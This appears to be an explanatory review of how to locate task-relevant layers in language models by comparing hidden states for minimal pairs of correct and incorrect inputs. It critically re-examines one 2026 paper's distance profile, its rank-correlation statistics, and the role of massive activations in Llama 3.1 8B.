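# Finding the layers of a language model that matter for a task by comparing hidden states on correct and incorrect inputs

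## Hidden states, layers and what it means to locate a computation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of similarly built layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. People who study or modify these models often want to know which layers matter for a task, such as telling a true statement from a false one. One way that takes little compute is to give the model two nearly identical texts, one correct and one wrong, and measure how far apart its internal states are after each layer. What one can learn from these distances depends on what the states contain, how the distances are computed, and what "matter" means.

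### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Each layer then updates every token's vector, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (Rao, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B with correct and incorrect inputs. This model has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

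A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the state that enters layer ℓ, h(ℓ+1) is the state that leaves it, and f is everything the layer computes. The layer first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens, so f also depends on their states, although the formula omits them. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. For example, if a token's embedding is (1, 0) and layer 0 adds (0.5, 1), the state becomes (1.5, 1). If layer 1 then adds (−0.5, 2), the state becomes (1, 3).

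Because every step is an addition, the state after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis of transformers on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel that each layer reads from and writes to. This description leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this omission matters little because, for a fixed input, normalisation mostly just reweights the contributions.

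Each layer adds its output to the stream, so if layer 3 adds something that separates correct texts from wrong ones, it is still there after layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it. This is true even if layers 4 to 20 do nothing with it. A difference found at layer 20 may therefore have arisen much earlier.

A model that produces text from left to right has to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. For each token, attention computes a score against every other token and converts the scores into weights. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the conversion, which makes their weights exactly zero. According to *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026), a prediction must not depend on later tokens, whether the model processes the full sequence or only its beginning.

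A token's hidden state at any layer depends only on that token and the tokens before it. For example, the hidden states for "Water freezes at" are the same at every layer in "Water freezes at 0°C" and "Water freezes at 4°C". The states can differ only from the digit onward.

### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Those two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ in as little text as possible. Here, one is correct and the other incorrect. The idea comes from linguistics, where the pair is a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered ungrammatical one. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rationale. Subtracting the hidden state of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one should cancel whatever the two sentences share and leave mostly a representation of the grammatical point at issue.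 Rao applies the idea to correctness. His examples include the water sentences and a pair of Python expressions, one comparing a string with its own reversal (a correct test for palindromes) and the other comparing it with the same string minus its first character. However, 0 and 4 are also different digits, and the difference between hidden states doesn't show which difference between the texts produced it.

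Each text yields one hidden state per token at every layer, and two texts may have different numbers of tokens. Mean pooling makes them comparable by averaging the hidden states of all tokens in a text into one vector at each layer. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) used it to compare English prompts with their translations, which rarely have the same number of tokens. They argue that it is a robust summary of a whole sequence but acknowledge that it hides divergence at individual tokens.

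Suppose, for example, that both texts have three tokens and each hidden state has two numbers. The hidden states for the correct text are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). Those for the incorrect text are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 2). The first two states match because only the last token differs, and the causal mask prevents earlier states from depending on it. Averaging the three states gives (1, 2) for the correct text and (2, 1) for the incorrect one.

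Cosine distance then compares the directions of the two averages. It equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In the example the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both vectors have length √5, so the product of the lengths is 5, the cosine is 4/5, and the distance is 0.2. Vectors that point the same way have distance 0, vectors at right angles have distance 1, and opposite vectors have distance 2. The vectors' lengths don't affect the distance, so replacing (2, 1) with (20, 10) still gives 0.2.

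Pooling changes the measured distance between the two texts. The final tokens alone, (0, 5) and (3, 2), have a cosine distance of about 0.45. Averaging each with two tokens that are identical in both texts reduces the distance by more than half.

### Readable, used, trainable

If the distance is large at some layer, asking whether that layer is "important" for the task combines three questions that need different experiments.

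Locating a computation in a model's layers can mean answering any of three questions. The first is at which layers an observer can tell correct inputs from incorrect ones using the hidden states alone. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden states. Measuring the distance between pooled states also addresses this question, since it involves observing the model without intervening on it. The second question is where the model uses the distinction, which means that changing what a layer computes or carries changes the output. The third is which layers to update in training to improve performance on the task the most while harming it the least elsewhere.

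Even a very small network can hold information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a network with three inputs and three internal units. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the first unit holds 2 + 3 = 5, the second holds the total, 9, and the third holds a copy of the last input, 4. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 9 and only the second unit contributes to it. A probe on the first unit would perfectly recover the sum of the first two inputs, whatever the inputs are, but deleting that unit would not change the output.

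An invented example can separate all three. Suppose a model with six layers, numbered 0 to 5, reads sums such as "5 + 8 = 16" and answers "valid" or "invalid". Layer 1 checks only whether the stated result is correctly odd or even. An odd number plus an even number must be odd, and 16 is even, so layer 1 writes a mark for "invalid" into the stream, and the output follows that mark. "5 + 8 = 15" passes the same check, so the model wrongly answers "valid". Layer 4 computes the exact sum, 13, which the model needs for other prompts, but nothing after layer 4 compares it with the stated result.

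Consider a probe that can compare two numbers but cannot add. After layer 1, it catches only the errors that the odd-even check catches. After layer 4, it finds both 13 and 15 in the stream and catches every error, so the distinction is most readable there. The model, however, uses layer 1. Its answers stop depending on the sum if layer 1 is bypassed, but none of them change if layer 4 is bypassed. If someone wants to repair the model by training a single layer, and each layer has room to add or to compare but not both, they have to train layer 5, because the exact sum is available only after layer 4. After that training, the model does use layer 4 for this task. The best layer to read, the layer the model uses and the layer to train can therefore change with the model's weights.

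*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) tested four small language models on worked arithmetic problems with and without errors. A linear probe could recover the correct sum only in the higher layers. The models' error check ran in the middle layers, before the sum was fully represented, and relied on attention heads that test whether two stated numbers match. In some problems the two numbers matched but were both wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, got only about 12% of these right. Adding its hidden state from layer 22 to the residual stream at layer 1 improved accuracy by around 81%, which is good evidence that the model had computed the information it needed, but too late for the check to use it.

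Hidden states can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a 12-layer image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from the states of image patches containing objects, yet copying those states from one image's run into another's could change the model's answer. In the final layers, probes on the same patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the states had no effect. The study used one small model and synthetic images of squares and rectangles, so it shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are in language models.

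If a probe can read something from a hidden state, that is still some evidence, though weak, that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the hidden states it reads into thousands of separate features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

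### Who needs to know

People who build monitors for a model's internal states mainly need a layer from which falsehood or deception can be detected, and the last layer is often a poor choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's hidden states as summaries of texts, and found that some intermediate layer nearly always beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average.

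The layer where a probe scores best seems to be a poor choice for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs to push its behaviour in some direction. Practitioners often choose that layer anyway. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with emotions, in models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best layer for probing was the last of 28. Adding a "joy" vector there raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55. The paper reports this as a 26-fold gap, but that compares four layers with one. Adding the same vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, so the gap between single layers is closer to sevenfold and less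 certain.

Engineers who prune a model, deleting layers to make it smaller and faster, need to know which layers it can do without. Those who fine-tune only some layers need to know which ones respond most to new training. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) call these two properties necessity and plasticity. Necessity is how much a model's loss (its prediction error) rises when a layer is bypassed, and plasticity is how much fine-tuning changes the layer. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the early layers were the most necessary and the late layers the most plastic. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the two properties were roughly unrelated. A single ranking of "important" layers would therefore be a poor guide for pruning, fine-tuning or both.

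Knowing which layers a model uses for a task may not help someone who wants to change the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that finds the layers through which a stored fact influences the output, and found that the method's results did not help in choosing which layer to edit to replace the fact.

Methods for studying layers differ mainly in how much they interfere with the model. Probes and distances between hidden states only observe it. Ablation removes or bypasses a layer to see how performance suffers, and its results can contradict geometric measures. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can leave the direction of its input almost unchanged and still have a large effect on performance. Activation patching copies hidden states from the run on one text into the run on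 another and records how the output changes. Gradient methods estimate these effects without running every swap. Learning where training works best requires training the model, so researchers fine-tune chosen layers and compare the results with those from other layers. They often use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

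## Measuring the distance between correct and incorrect inputs

In April 2026 Rao, an independent researcher, wanted to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B by training only some of its 32 layers. To choose them, he gave each layer a score that is simple to compute, the correctness distance δ, and picked the ten layers with the highest scores. He also scored the layers on how much they depend on the positions of tokens, and concluded that the layers sensitive to correctness and the layers sensitive to position are at opposite ends of the network. This conclusion conflicts with the figures in the paper's appendix.

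### From 15 pairs to one number per layer

Rao wrote 15 minimal pairs by hand, five in each of three domains. The code pairs contrast correct Python with nearly correct Python, the factual pairs contrast a true statement with a plausible error, and the mathematical pairs contrast a correct derivation with a subtly wrong one. The paper prints only two of the pairs, the palindrome expressions and the water sentences, so readers cannot check how closely the texts match in the other 13. Rao kept the syntactic differences within each pair minimal so that differences between hidden states would reflect meaning and not surface form, but he included no control pairs, in which both texts are correct and the wording differs just as much.

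He gives the model each of the 30 texts separately, in one forward pass per text, meaning that the model processes the text once without any training. At every layer he mean-pools the hidden states into one vector, h⁺(ℓ) for the correct text x⁺ and h⁻(ℓ) for the incorrect text x⁻. The score for that pair at layer ℓ is the cosine distance between the two:

δ(ℓ, x⁺, x⁻) = distance(h⁺(ℓ), h⁻(ℓ))

To get one number per layer, he averages the pairs within each domain and then averages the domains:

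δ(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ_{τ ∈ T} (1/|P_τ|) Σ_{(x⁺, x⁻) ∈ P_τ} δ(ℓ, x⁺, x⁻)

Here T is the set of three domains and P_τ is the set of five pairs in domain τ. If the code pairs at some layer average 0.006, the factual pairs 0.002 and the mathematical pairs 0.001, then δ at that layer is 0.003. Averaging within each domain and then across domains gives the same result as averaging all 15 pairs at once, because each domain has the same number of pairs.

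The measurement takes only 30 forward passes on short texts and 480 cosines (15 pairs at 32 layers), with no gradients or training. Rao puts the computing cost of his whole project, including the fine-tuning, at about $100.

Rounding can ruin the measurement. Rao ran the model with its weights compressed to four bits each and did the arithmetic in bfloat16, a compact number format. Just below 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a cosine of 0.9999 rounds to 1 and the distance becomes 0. Anyone repeating the measurement has to convert the hidden states to a more precise format before computing the cosine, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) did when comparing clean and corrupted prompts. Rao presumably did the same, since his smallest published distance is about 0.00001.

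### What the average leaves out

Rao publishes the average over all 15 pairs, but not the spread between pairs or the profile of each domain. His largest value, 0.0162 at the last layer, could come from 15 pairs near 0.0162, or from 14 pairs at 0.001 and one at 0.229.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states for prompts ending in the right answer with those for prompts ending in a wrong one, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The two sets of hidden states tended to be further apart on factual questions than on reasoning questions. The paper suggests that this is because a wrong factual answer often names a different thing altogether, while a wrong reasoning answer is often close to the right one and similarly worded. It therefore treats the pattern as an association between the type of benchmark and the geometry of the hidden states, and warns against interpreting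 it as a separation of truth from falsehood.

Text length also affects the result, because mean pooling includes the identical hidden states that come before the first difference. A long derivation with an error in its last line will therefore tend to have a smaller distance than a short sentence with a wrong number in the middle, regardless of how the model processes either error. Other researchers avoid this by comparing only some of the tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* uses only the final token. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) compares 134 matched pairs only at the tokens that carry the relevant content. Unlike Rao, it also scales each token's vector to length 1 before averaging, so that a token with an unusually long vector can't dominate the average.

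Cosine distance also ignores the lengths of the pooled vectors, which may carry information about correctness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how far hidden states move from layer to layer and from token to token, and used this to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On the Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering, straight-line distance predicted correctness far better than cosine similarity did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Rao used, cosine measures could match or beat straight-line distance. These experiments measured movement within a single run rather than the distance between two texts, so they support Rao's choice only indirectly.

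δ also measures only the size of each difference, not whether the differences point the same way from one pair to the next. If one error shifts the pooled state slightly to the left and another shifts it equally far to the right, both pairs add the same amount to δ even though the shifts have no "incorrect" direction in common. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* measured this agreement in direction for grammar by computing the cosine similarity between the difference vectors of two pairs. A layer with a tiny δ can still be easy for a probe to read if every error shifts the state by the same small amount in the same direction, because the probe can learn that direction.

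The parts of δ predate Rao's work, although Rao describes δ as novel. *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024) applied cosine similarity to true and false answers at each layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using 200 question-answer pairs. In one of its examples, correct answers had an average similarity of 0.85 to the group of correct answers, and false answers had 0.59. Rao's addition was to rank layers for fine-tuning by the distance between paired texts.

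### The profile of Llama 3.1 8B

The paper's appendix lists δ for all 32 layers. The distances are easier to picture as angles, given by arccos(1 − δ). Each result is the angle that corresponds to the average distance, not the average of the 15 angles.

| Layer | δ | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00513 | 5.8° |
| 1 | 0.0000107 | 0.27° |
| 5 | 0.000105 | 0.83° |
| 10 | 0.000305 | 1.4° |
| 15 | 0.000777 | 2.3° |
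| 20 | 0.00129 | 2.9° |
| 25 | 0.00249 | 4.0° |
| 30 | 0.00562 | 6.1° |
| 31 | 0.0162 | 10.3° |

The pooled states of the correct and incorrect texts are nearly parallel at every layer. Even at layer 31, they are about 10 degrees apart. From layer 1 onwards, δ rises at every layer, by a factor of about 1,500 in total, and nearly triples in the last step.

The distance falls about 480-fold between layer 0 and layer 1, so the profile is monotonically increasing, as Rao calls it, only if the first step is left out. He treats layer 0 as a special case and attributes its high value to the first block working directly on the token embeddings. That doesn't explain why almost all of the distance is gone one layer later, since a layer can only add to the residual stream. More likely, something large and common to both texts enters the stream and makes the difference between them small by comparison.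 The exact location of the fall is also uncertain. Common software for running such models returns 33 sets of hidden states for a 32-layer model, starting with the embeddings, but Rao lists 32 and doesn't explain which one he left out.

Rao calls the ten layers with the largest δ, which are layers 0 and 23 to 31, the task-sensitive layers. The later group starts at layer 23 because Rao chose to take ten layers, not because the distance jumps there. The distance rises by 13% from layer 21 to 22 and by another 13% from layer 22 to 23, and every step between layers 13 and 29 is a rise of 7% to 18%. If Rao had taken 15 layers, the later group would have started at layer 18.

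He interprets the rise as the model building up meaning gradually, with the final layers making the finest semantic distinctions just before the output. The profile is compatible with this, but it would look much the same if later layers enlarged any difference between two texts, including differences unrelated to meaning.

### Limits, code and related results

Rao acknowledges that he tested only one model family and that 15 handmade pairs are few. He conjectures that the rising pattern will hold in other models, with different layer numbers.

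The closest test of that conjecture so far is in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, where Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to compare clean texts with corrupted versions. They tested five models on grade-school mathematics problems with six kinds of corruption, including typos and the misread letters typical of scanned documents. They do not cite Rao and seem to have arrived at the measure independently.

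In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Rao's model, the distance also grew with depth. Averaged over the six corruptions, it was 5.3 times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the shallowest third, compared with about 7 times in Rao's published profile. Typos in a mathematics problem don't make it incorrect in Rao's sense, so the similar shape weakens the case that his profile reflects correctness in particular. The comparison is rough because the texts and the exact model differ.

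The distance also grew with depth in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but in Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B it was large in the earliest layers and had shrunk by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer. Labiosa and colleagues also found that the way the distance varied across layers in Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B hardly changed between three sets of tasks, with rank correlations above 0.95. This pattern may therefore depend more on the model than on the task. If corrections produce the same pattern as corruptions, ranking the layers of Phi-3.5-mini by δ could select a very different set from Rao's.

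Rao's numbers are harder to reproduce than they should be, because he promises to release the code, data and figures but the paper gives no address for them. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no revised version or public repository, and no later work seems to have used δ under that name.

### The comparison with positional encoding

Rao's main theoretical claim concerns how δ relates to the way a model keeps track of word order. Llama uses rotary position encoding, or RoPE. When attention scores one token against another, it multiplies a query vector from the token that is gathering information with a key vector from the token that supplies it. RoPE first splits each of these vectors, which have 128 numbers, into 64 pairs of numbers, and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

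angle(m, i) = m × base^(−2i/128)

The index i runs from 0 to 63, and the base in Llama 3.1 is 500,000. RoPE rotates both queries and keys, so the result depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions in the text.

To see how much a layer relies on this, Rao doubled the base at one layer and measured how the model's loss changed:

influence(ℓ) = loss with the base doubled at layer ℓ − loss of the unaltered model

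Doubling the base multiplies the angle for pair i by 2^(−2i/128). The first pair rotates at the same speed as before and the last about half as fast, which distorts the layer's information about the distance between tokens. Rao states that a larger absolute influence means a greater dependence on precise positional encoding.

He reports that the ten most influential layers are 0 to 9, and that they share only layer 0 with the ten layers that have the largest δ. He then computes Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the layers on the two scores and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order):

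r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is 32. He obtains −0.735, with a p-value of 1.66 × 10⁻⁶, and calls the result "anti-localization". He attributes this to early layers establishing order and syntax, and late layers working on meaning after positional information has been absorbed.

The appendix lists the influence values beside δ. All 32 are negative, ranging from −0.001 at layer 0 to −0.065 at layer 21. Taken literally, they mean that distorting the positions at any layer made the model slightly better. Rao does not comment on this odd result, and the signs in the table may be reversed. Either way, layers 0 to 9 have the ten smallest absolute values. They rank highest only when the layers are sorted by signed value, which puts −0.001 above −0.065 even though it is the smaller effect.

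One can redo the comparison from the published table:

| Influence ranked by | Correlation with δ | Ten most influential layers | Shared with the ten largest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed value | −0.76 | 0 to 9 | 1 |
| Absolute size | +0.76 | 21, 22, 25 to 31, and either 23 or 24 | 8 |

Ranking by signed value reproduces Rao's top ten exactly and gives a correlation close to his. Ranking by absolute size, as his definition requires, reverses the finding, because the layers with the largest δ are then mostly those where altering the positions changes the loss most.

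This calculation uses figures that Rao rounded to three decimal places, which leaves several layers tied, including layers 23 and 24. The correlation's absolute value stays between 0.75 and 0.76 no matter how the ties are broken. Rounding therefore can't explain the reversal or fully explain the small gap between −0.76 and the published −0.735.

Layer 0 weakens the positive correlation because it has the third-largest δ but the smallest influence of any layer. Without it, the correlation over the remaining 31 layers rises to about 0.91. Its small influence also contradicts Rao's description of it as the only layer prominent on both scores.

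The two sets of ten layers have only one in common, which is not strong evidence on its own. Rao notes that two random sets of ten from 32 layers would share about 3.1 on average, and describes his overlap as well below that. But two random sets share one layer or none about 9% of the time.

The paper is also unclear about how many of the influence values were measured. Rao writes that he probed all 32 layers, but in the same sentence he says he used linear interpolation for unprobed layers. An interpolated value is computed from neighbouring layers' values, so it adds no information about its own layer.

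None of this affects the fine-tuning experiment directly, since Rao chose its layers by δ and compared them with randomly chosen ones.

### Why the p-value is too small

The evidence for the opposite of anti-localization, that correctness and position matter in the same layers, is also weak. The correlation is +0.76, but the paper's p-value rests on an assumption that does not hold for layers.

A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were in fact unrelated. The usual test computes

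T = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and compares T with a standard table. For r = −0.735 and n = 32, T is −5.94, which gives Rao's figure of 1.66 × 10⁻⁶. The test assumes 32 independent observations. But the hidden state that leaves a layer is the state that entered it plus a correction, so δ at layer 20 is bound to be close to δ at layer 19. Thirty-two points on a smooth curve contain much less information than 32 separate measurements.

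Two quantities that both change slowly often correlate by accident. The Transmitter describes a deliberately absurd demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, who reported in 2021 that the activity of 70% of the neurons he examined in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Slow drift in both was enough to produce the correlation.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the dependent ones. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, give the standard formula:

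ν = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) a_k b_k)

The sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1, where a_k is the correlation between values of the first score at layers k apart, and b_k is the same correlation for the second score. If neighbouring layers correlate at 0.9 in both scores, layers two apart at 0.9², and so on, then 32 layers count as about four independent observations. Labiosa and colleagues found a similar number for their own layer profiles, typically three to five.

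The correction greatly affects the p-value here. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes the t test with the effective sample size in place of n. With five effective observations, a correlation of −0.735 has a p-value of about 0.16, and with four, about 0.27. The p-value would fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05 with about eight.

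This correction may still be too generous, because it is meant for series that fluctuate around a stable level, and both of Rao's scores drift with depth. They are more like random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, prove that Spearman correlations between unrelated random walks stay widely scattered however long the walks become. In their simulations of 2,000 steps, the usual test at the 5% level gave a false positive for unrelated walks about 94% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.81, which is higher than both Rao's correlation of 0.735 and the recalculated 0.76.

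The analogy is imperfect because a network has 32 layers, not 2,000, and δ is not a random walk, since it rises 30 times in a row. But the scatter was almost the same in walks of 100 steps, and the steady rise makes the problem worse, because δ then ranks the layers almost exactly by their number. The layer number has a rank correlation of +0.84 with δ, and the usual test gives it an even smaller p-value than the one Rao reports. Anything else that rises steadily through the network would give an equally strong correlation, so the correlation shows little more than that the influence values also grow with depth.

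The same problem affects other work on layers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) treats each layer as one observation when it computes rank correlations between a cosine score and a gradient-based measure of sensitivity. Labiosa and colleagues estimated significance more carefully, by resampling blocks of five adjacent layers, which preserves the dependence between neighbours. But they report a p-value below 0.001 for a correlation of −0.72 between the distance and the results of activation patching in Llama-3-8B. That is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of three to five effective observations, because with so few, a t test of this correlation does not come close to significance.

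More pairs of texts would make δ at each layer more precise, but the number of layers would stay at 32. A better test would repeat the comparison on many separately trained models and count each model as one observation.

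## How vector geometry shapes the distance profile

The angle between the pooled states of two texts depends on how much those states differ and how long they are as vectors. Anything that lengthens both pooled states equally, without adding to the difference, makes δ smaller. In Llama models, the first token of a text can do this alone, because its state is far longer than the others and is the same in both texts. This could account for most of the rise in Rao's profile, but the explanation is untested.

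### The small-angle form

Call the pooled state of the correct text a, that of the incorrect text b, and their difference d = b − a. One part of d is parallel to a and only makes the vector longer or shorter, which cosine distance ignores. The other part, d⊥, is perpendicular to a and turns it. For a small angle θ, measured in radians, θ is about |d⊥| / |a| and 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2. Therefore

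δ ≈ |d⊥|² / (2|a|²)

A vector's norm is its length, |a|. If the two pooled states have similar norms, the error is only about 2% even at 10.3°, the largest angle in Rao's profile.

Rearranging the formula gives |d⊥| / |a| ≈ √(2δ), which is easier to interpret. In Rao's profile, the perpendicular difference is about 0.5% of the pooled state's norm at layer 1, 11% at layer 30 and 18% at layer 31. Because δ grows with the square of this ratio, the 1,500-fold rise in δ corresponds to a 39-fold rise in the ratio.

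Dividing by the number of tokens changes a vector's norm but not its direction, so sums can replace averages. Let P be the sum of the hidden states before the edit, and S⁺ and S⁻ the sums from the edit onwards in the correct and incorrect text. Because of the causal mask, P is the same in both runs and drops out of the difference:

δ ≈ |(S⁻ − S⁺)⊥|² / (2|P + S⁺|²)

P appears only in the denominator, so each token before the edit lowers δ unless its vector points away from the rest of the text.

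The effect of text length follows from a simple case. Suppose a text has n tokens, of which k come at or after the edit. All states have norm r and point roughly the same way, and the edit moves each of the k states by the same perpendicular amount e. Then

δ ≈ (k/n)² × e²/(2r²)

An edit halfway through the text produces a quarter of the δ of an edit at the start. In a text of 20 tokens, an edit to the last token produces 1/400 of it, even though the edit moves each affected state just as far. If the changes at different tokens point in unrelated directions, δ scales with k instead of k², so a late edit reduces it less. If only the edited token changes noticeably, doubling the length of the text divides δ by four.

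Token norms are very unequal, and the inequality changes with depth, which can change the shape of the distance profile. If all tokens had similar norms at every layer, the factor (k/n)² would only scale the profile.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of the individual numbers in hidden states are enormous. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of a short text contain about 40,000 numbers at one layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, and the median is 0.2. In each model, massive activations occupy the same few coordinates for every text. They usually belong to the first token, and in some models also to full stops, line breaks or words such as "of".

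These values barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero where they first appeared ruined the model's predictions, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference, so the model relies on them as constants.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these large values appear and disappear. One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward networks, write them into the residual stream. These networks respond to one direction in their input, and their output grows with the square of the input's component along it. Later blocks usually add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates, so the large values persist until a late block cancels them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, this is the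 feed-forward network of the final layer, which is the last of 64 blocks because each layer counts as two.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Its state at every layer therefore depends only on which token it is. Llama's tokenizer normally starts every text with the same marker, so the first token's state is exactly the same across all prompts, not just within a minimal pair. In Llama 3.2 3B, the norm of this state is 1.13 at the embedding, 19.9 after layer 0, about 594 in the middle of the network, and 248 at layer 27, the last.

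### How one shared token can create a rising profile

In this invented example, the first token's state has norm 400 at both an early and a late layer. The sum of the other tokens' states has norm 10 at the early layer and 200 at the late one. At both layers, the difference between the two texts has a norm 20% as large as that sum's, and the first token's state, the sum of the others and the difference are all perpendicular to each other.

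| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the first token's state | 400 | 400 |
| Norm of the sum of the other states | 10 | 200 |
| Norm of the difference between texts | 2 | 40 |
| δ with all tokens | 0.0000125 | 0.004 |
| δ without the first token | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At the early layer, the squared norm of the whole sum is 400² + 10² = 160,100, so δ is 2² / (2 × 160,100), or about 0.0000125. At the late layer, δ is 40² / (2 × 200,000) = 0.004. The distance is 320 times larger at the late layer, although the other tokens differ by the same proportion at both layers. Without the first token, δ is 0.02 at both layers (4/200 and 1,600/80,000).

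The norms are chosen to give distances of about the size that Rao published for layers 1 and 30, so the resemblance is not evidence. The fall at layer 1 and the jump at layer 31 in his profile are more informative. Both would occur if a large state shared by the two texts entered the residual stream at layer 1 and the last layer cancelled it. The shared state would then dilute the difference between the texts at every layer except 0 and 31. Between those two layers, the relative difference would have grown by a factor of about 1.8, far less than the 39-fold rise measured from layer 1.

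The smooth rise between the breaks requires the difference to grow about 23-fold relative to the pooled state from layer 1 to layer 30, which is plausible. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that the first token's norm can be more than 1,000 times the other tokens' norms in the middle layers and less than 10 times in the last layers. The gap narrows mostly because the other tokens' norms grow.

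Recomputing δ without position 0, which takes the same 30 forward passes, would test whether dilution explains the profile. If it does, the fall at layer 1 should vanish and the rise should become much flatter. If δ still climbs by a factor of hundreds, the explanation is wrong.

### Where the large state begins

The explanation holds only if massive activations first appear at layer 1 of Rao's profile, and the published accounts of Llama 3 models disagree about where they start. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, trace them in Llama 3 8B to the feed-forward network of layer 2, counting from 1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented them in the same model by intervening one layer earlier, at layer 0 when counting from 0. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, instead give layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its Instruct version, which Rao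 used.

The disagreement may come partly from different criteria. Shi and colleagues look for one layer where the values jump several hundredfold, and they note that in Llama 3.1 the first token's norm keeps growing afterwards. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first token's norm grows 18-fold in the first layer and another 30-fold by the middle of the network, according to the norms Ruscio and colleagues report. If the growth comes in stages, researchers using different criteria could identify different stages.

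Rao's profile fits the earlier start better. If the average includes the first token, a several-hundredfold jump at layer 7 should make δ fall there, but δ rises by about a third. The late start would also not explain the fall at layer 1.

Another doubt is that Rao's layer numbering is unclear. If layer 0 is the output of the first layer, then layer 1 is the second layer, where Oh and colleagues locate the origin, and layer 31 is the output of the last layer, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues locate the cancellation. Both breaks then match the locations in those papers. If layer 0 is the embedding, the fall happens in the first layer, which is consistent with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, but Rao's list stops one layer before the cancellation, so something else must cause the final jump.

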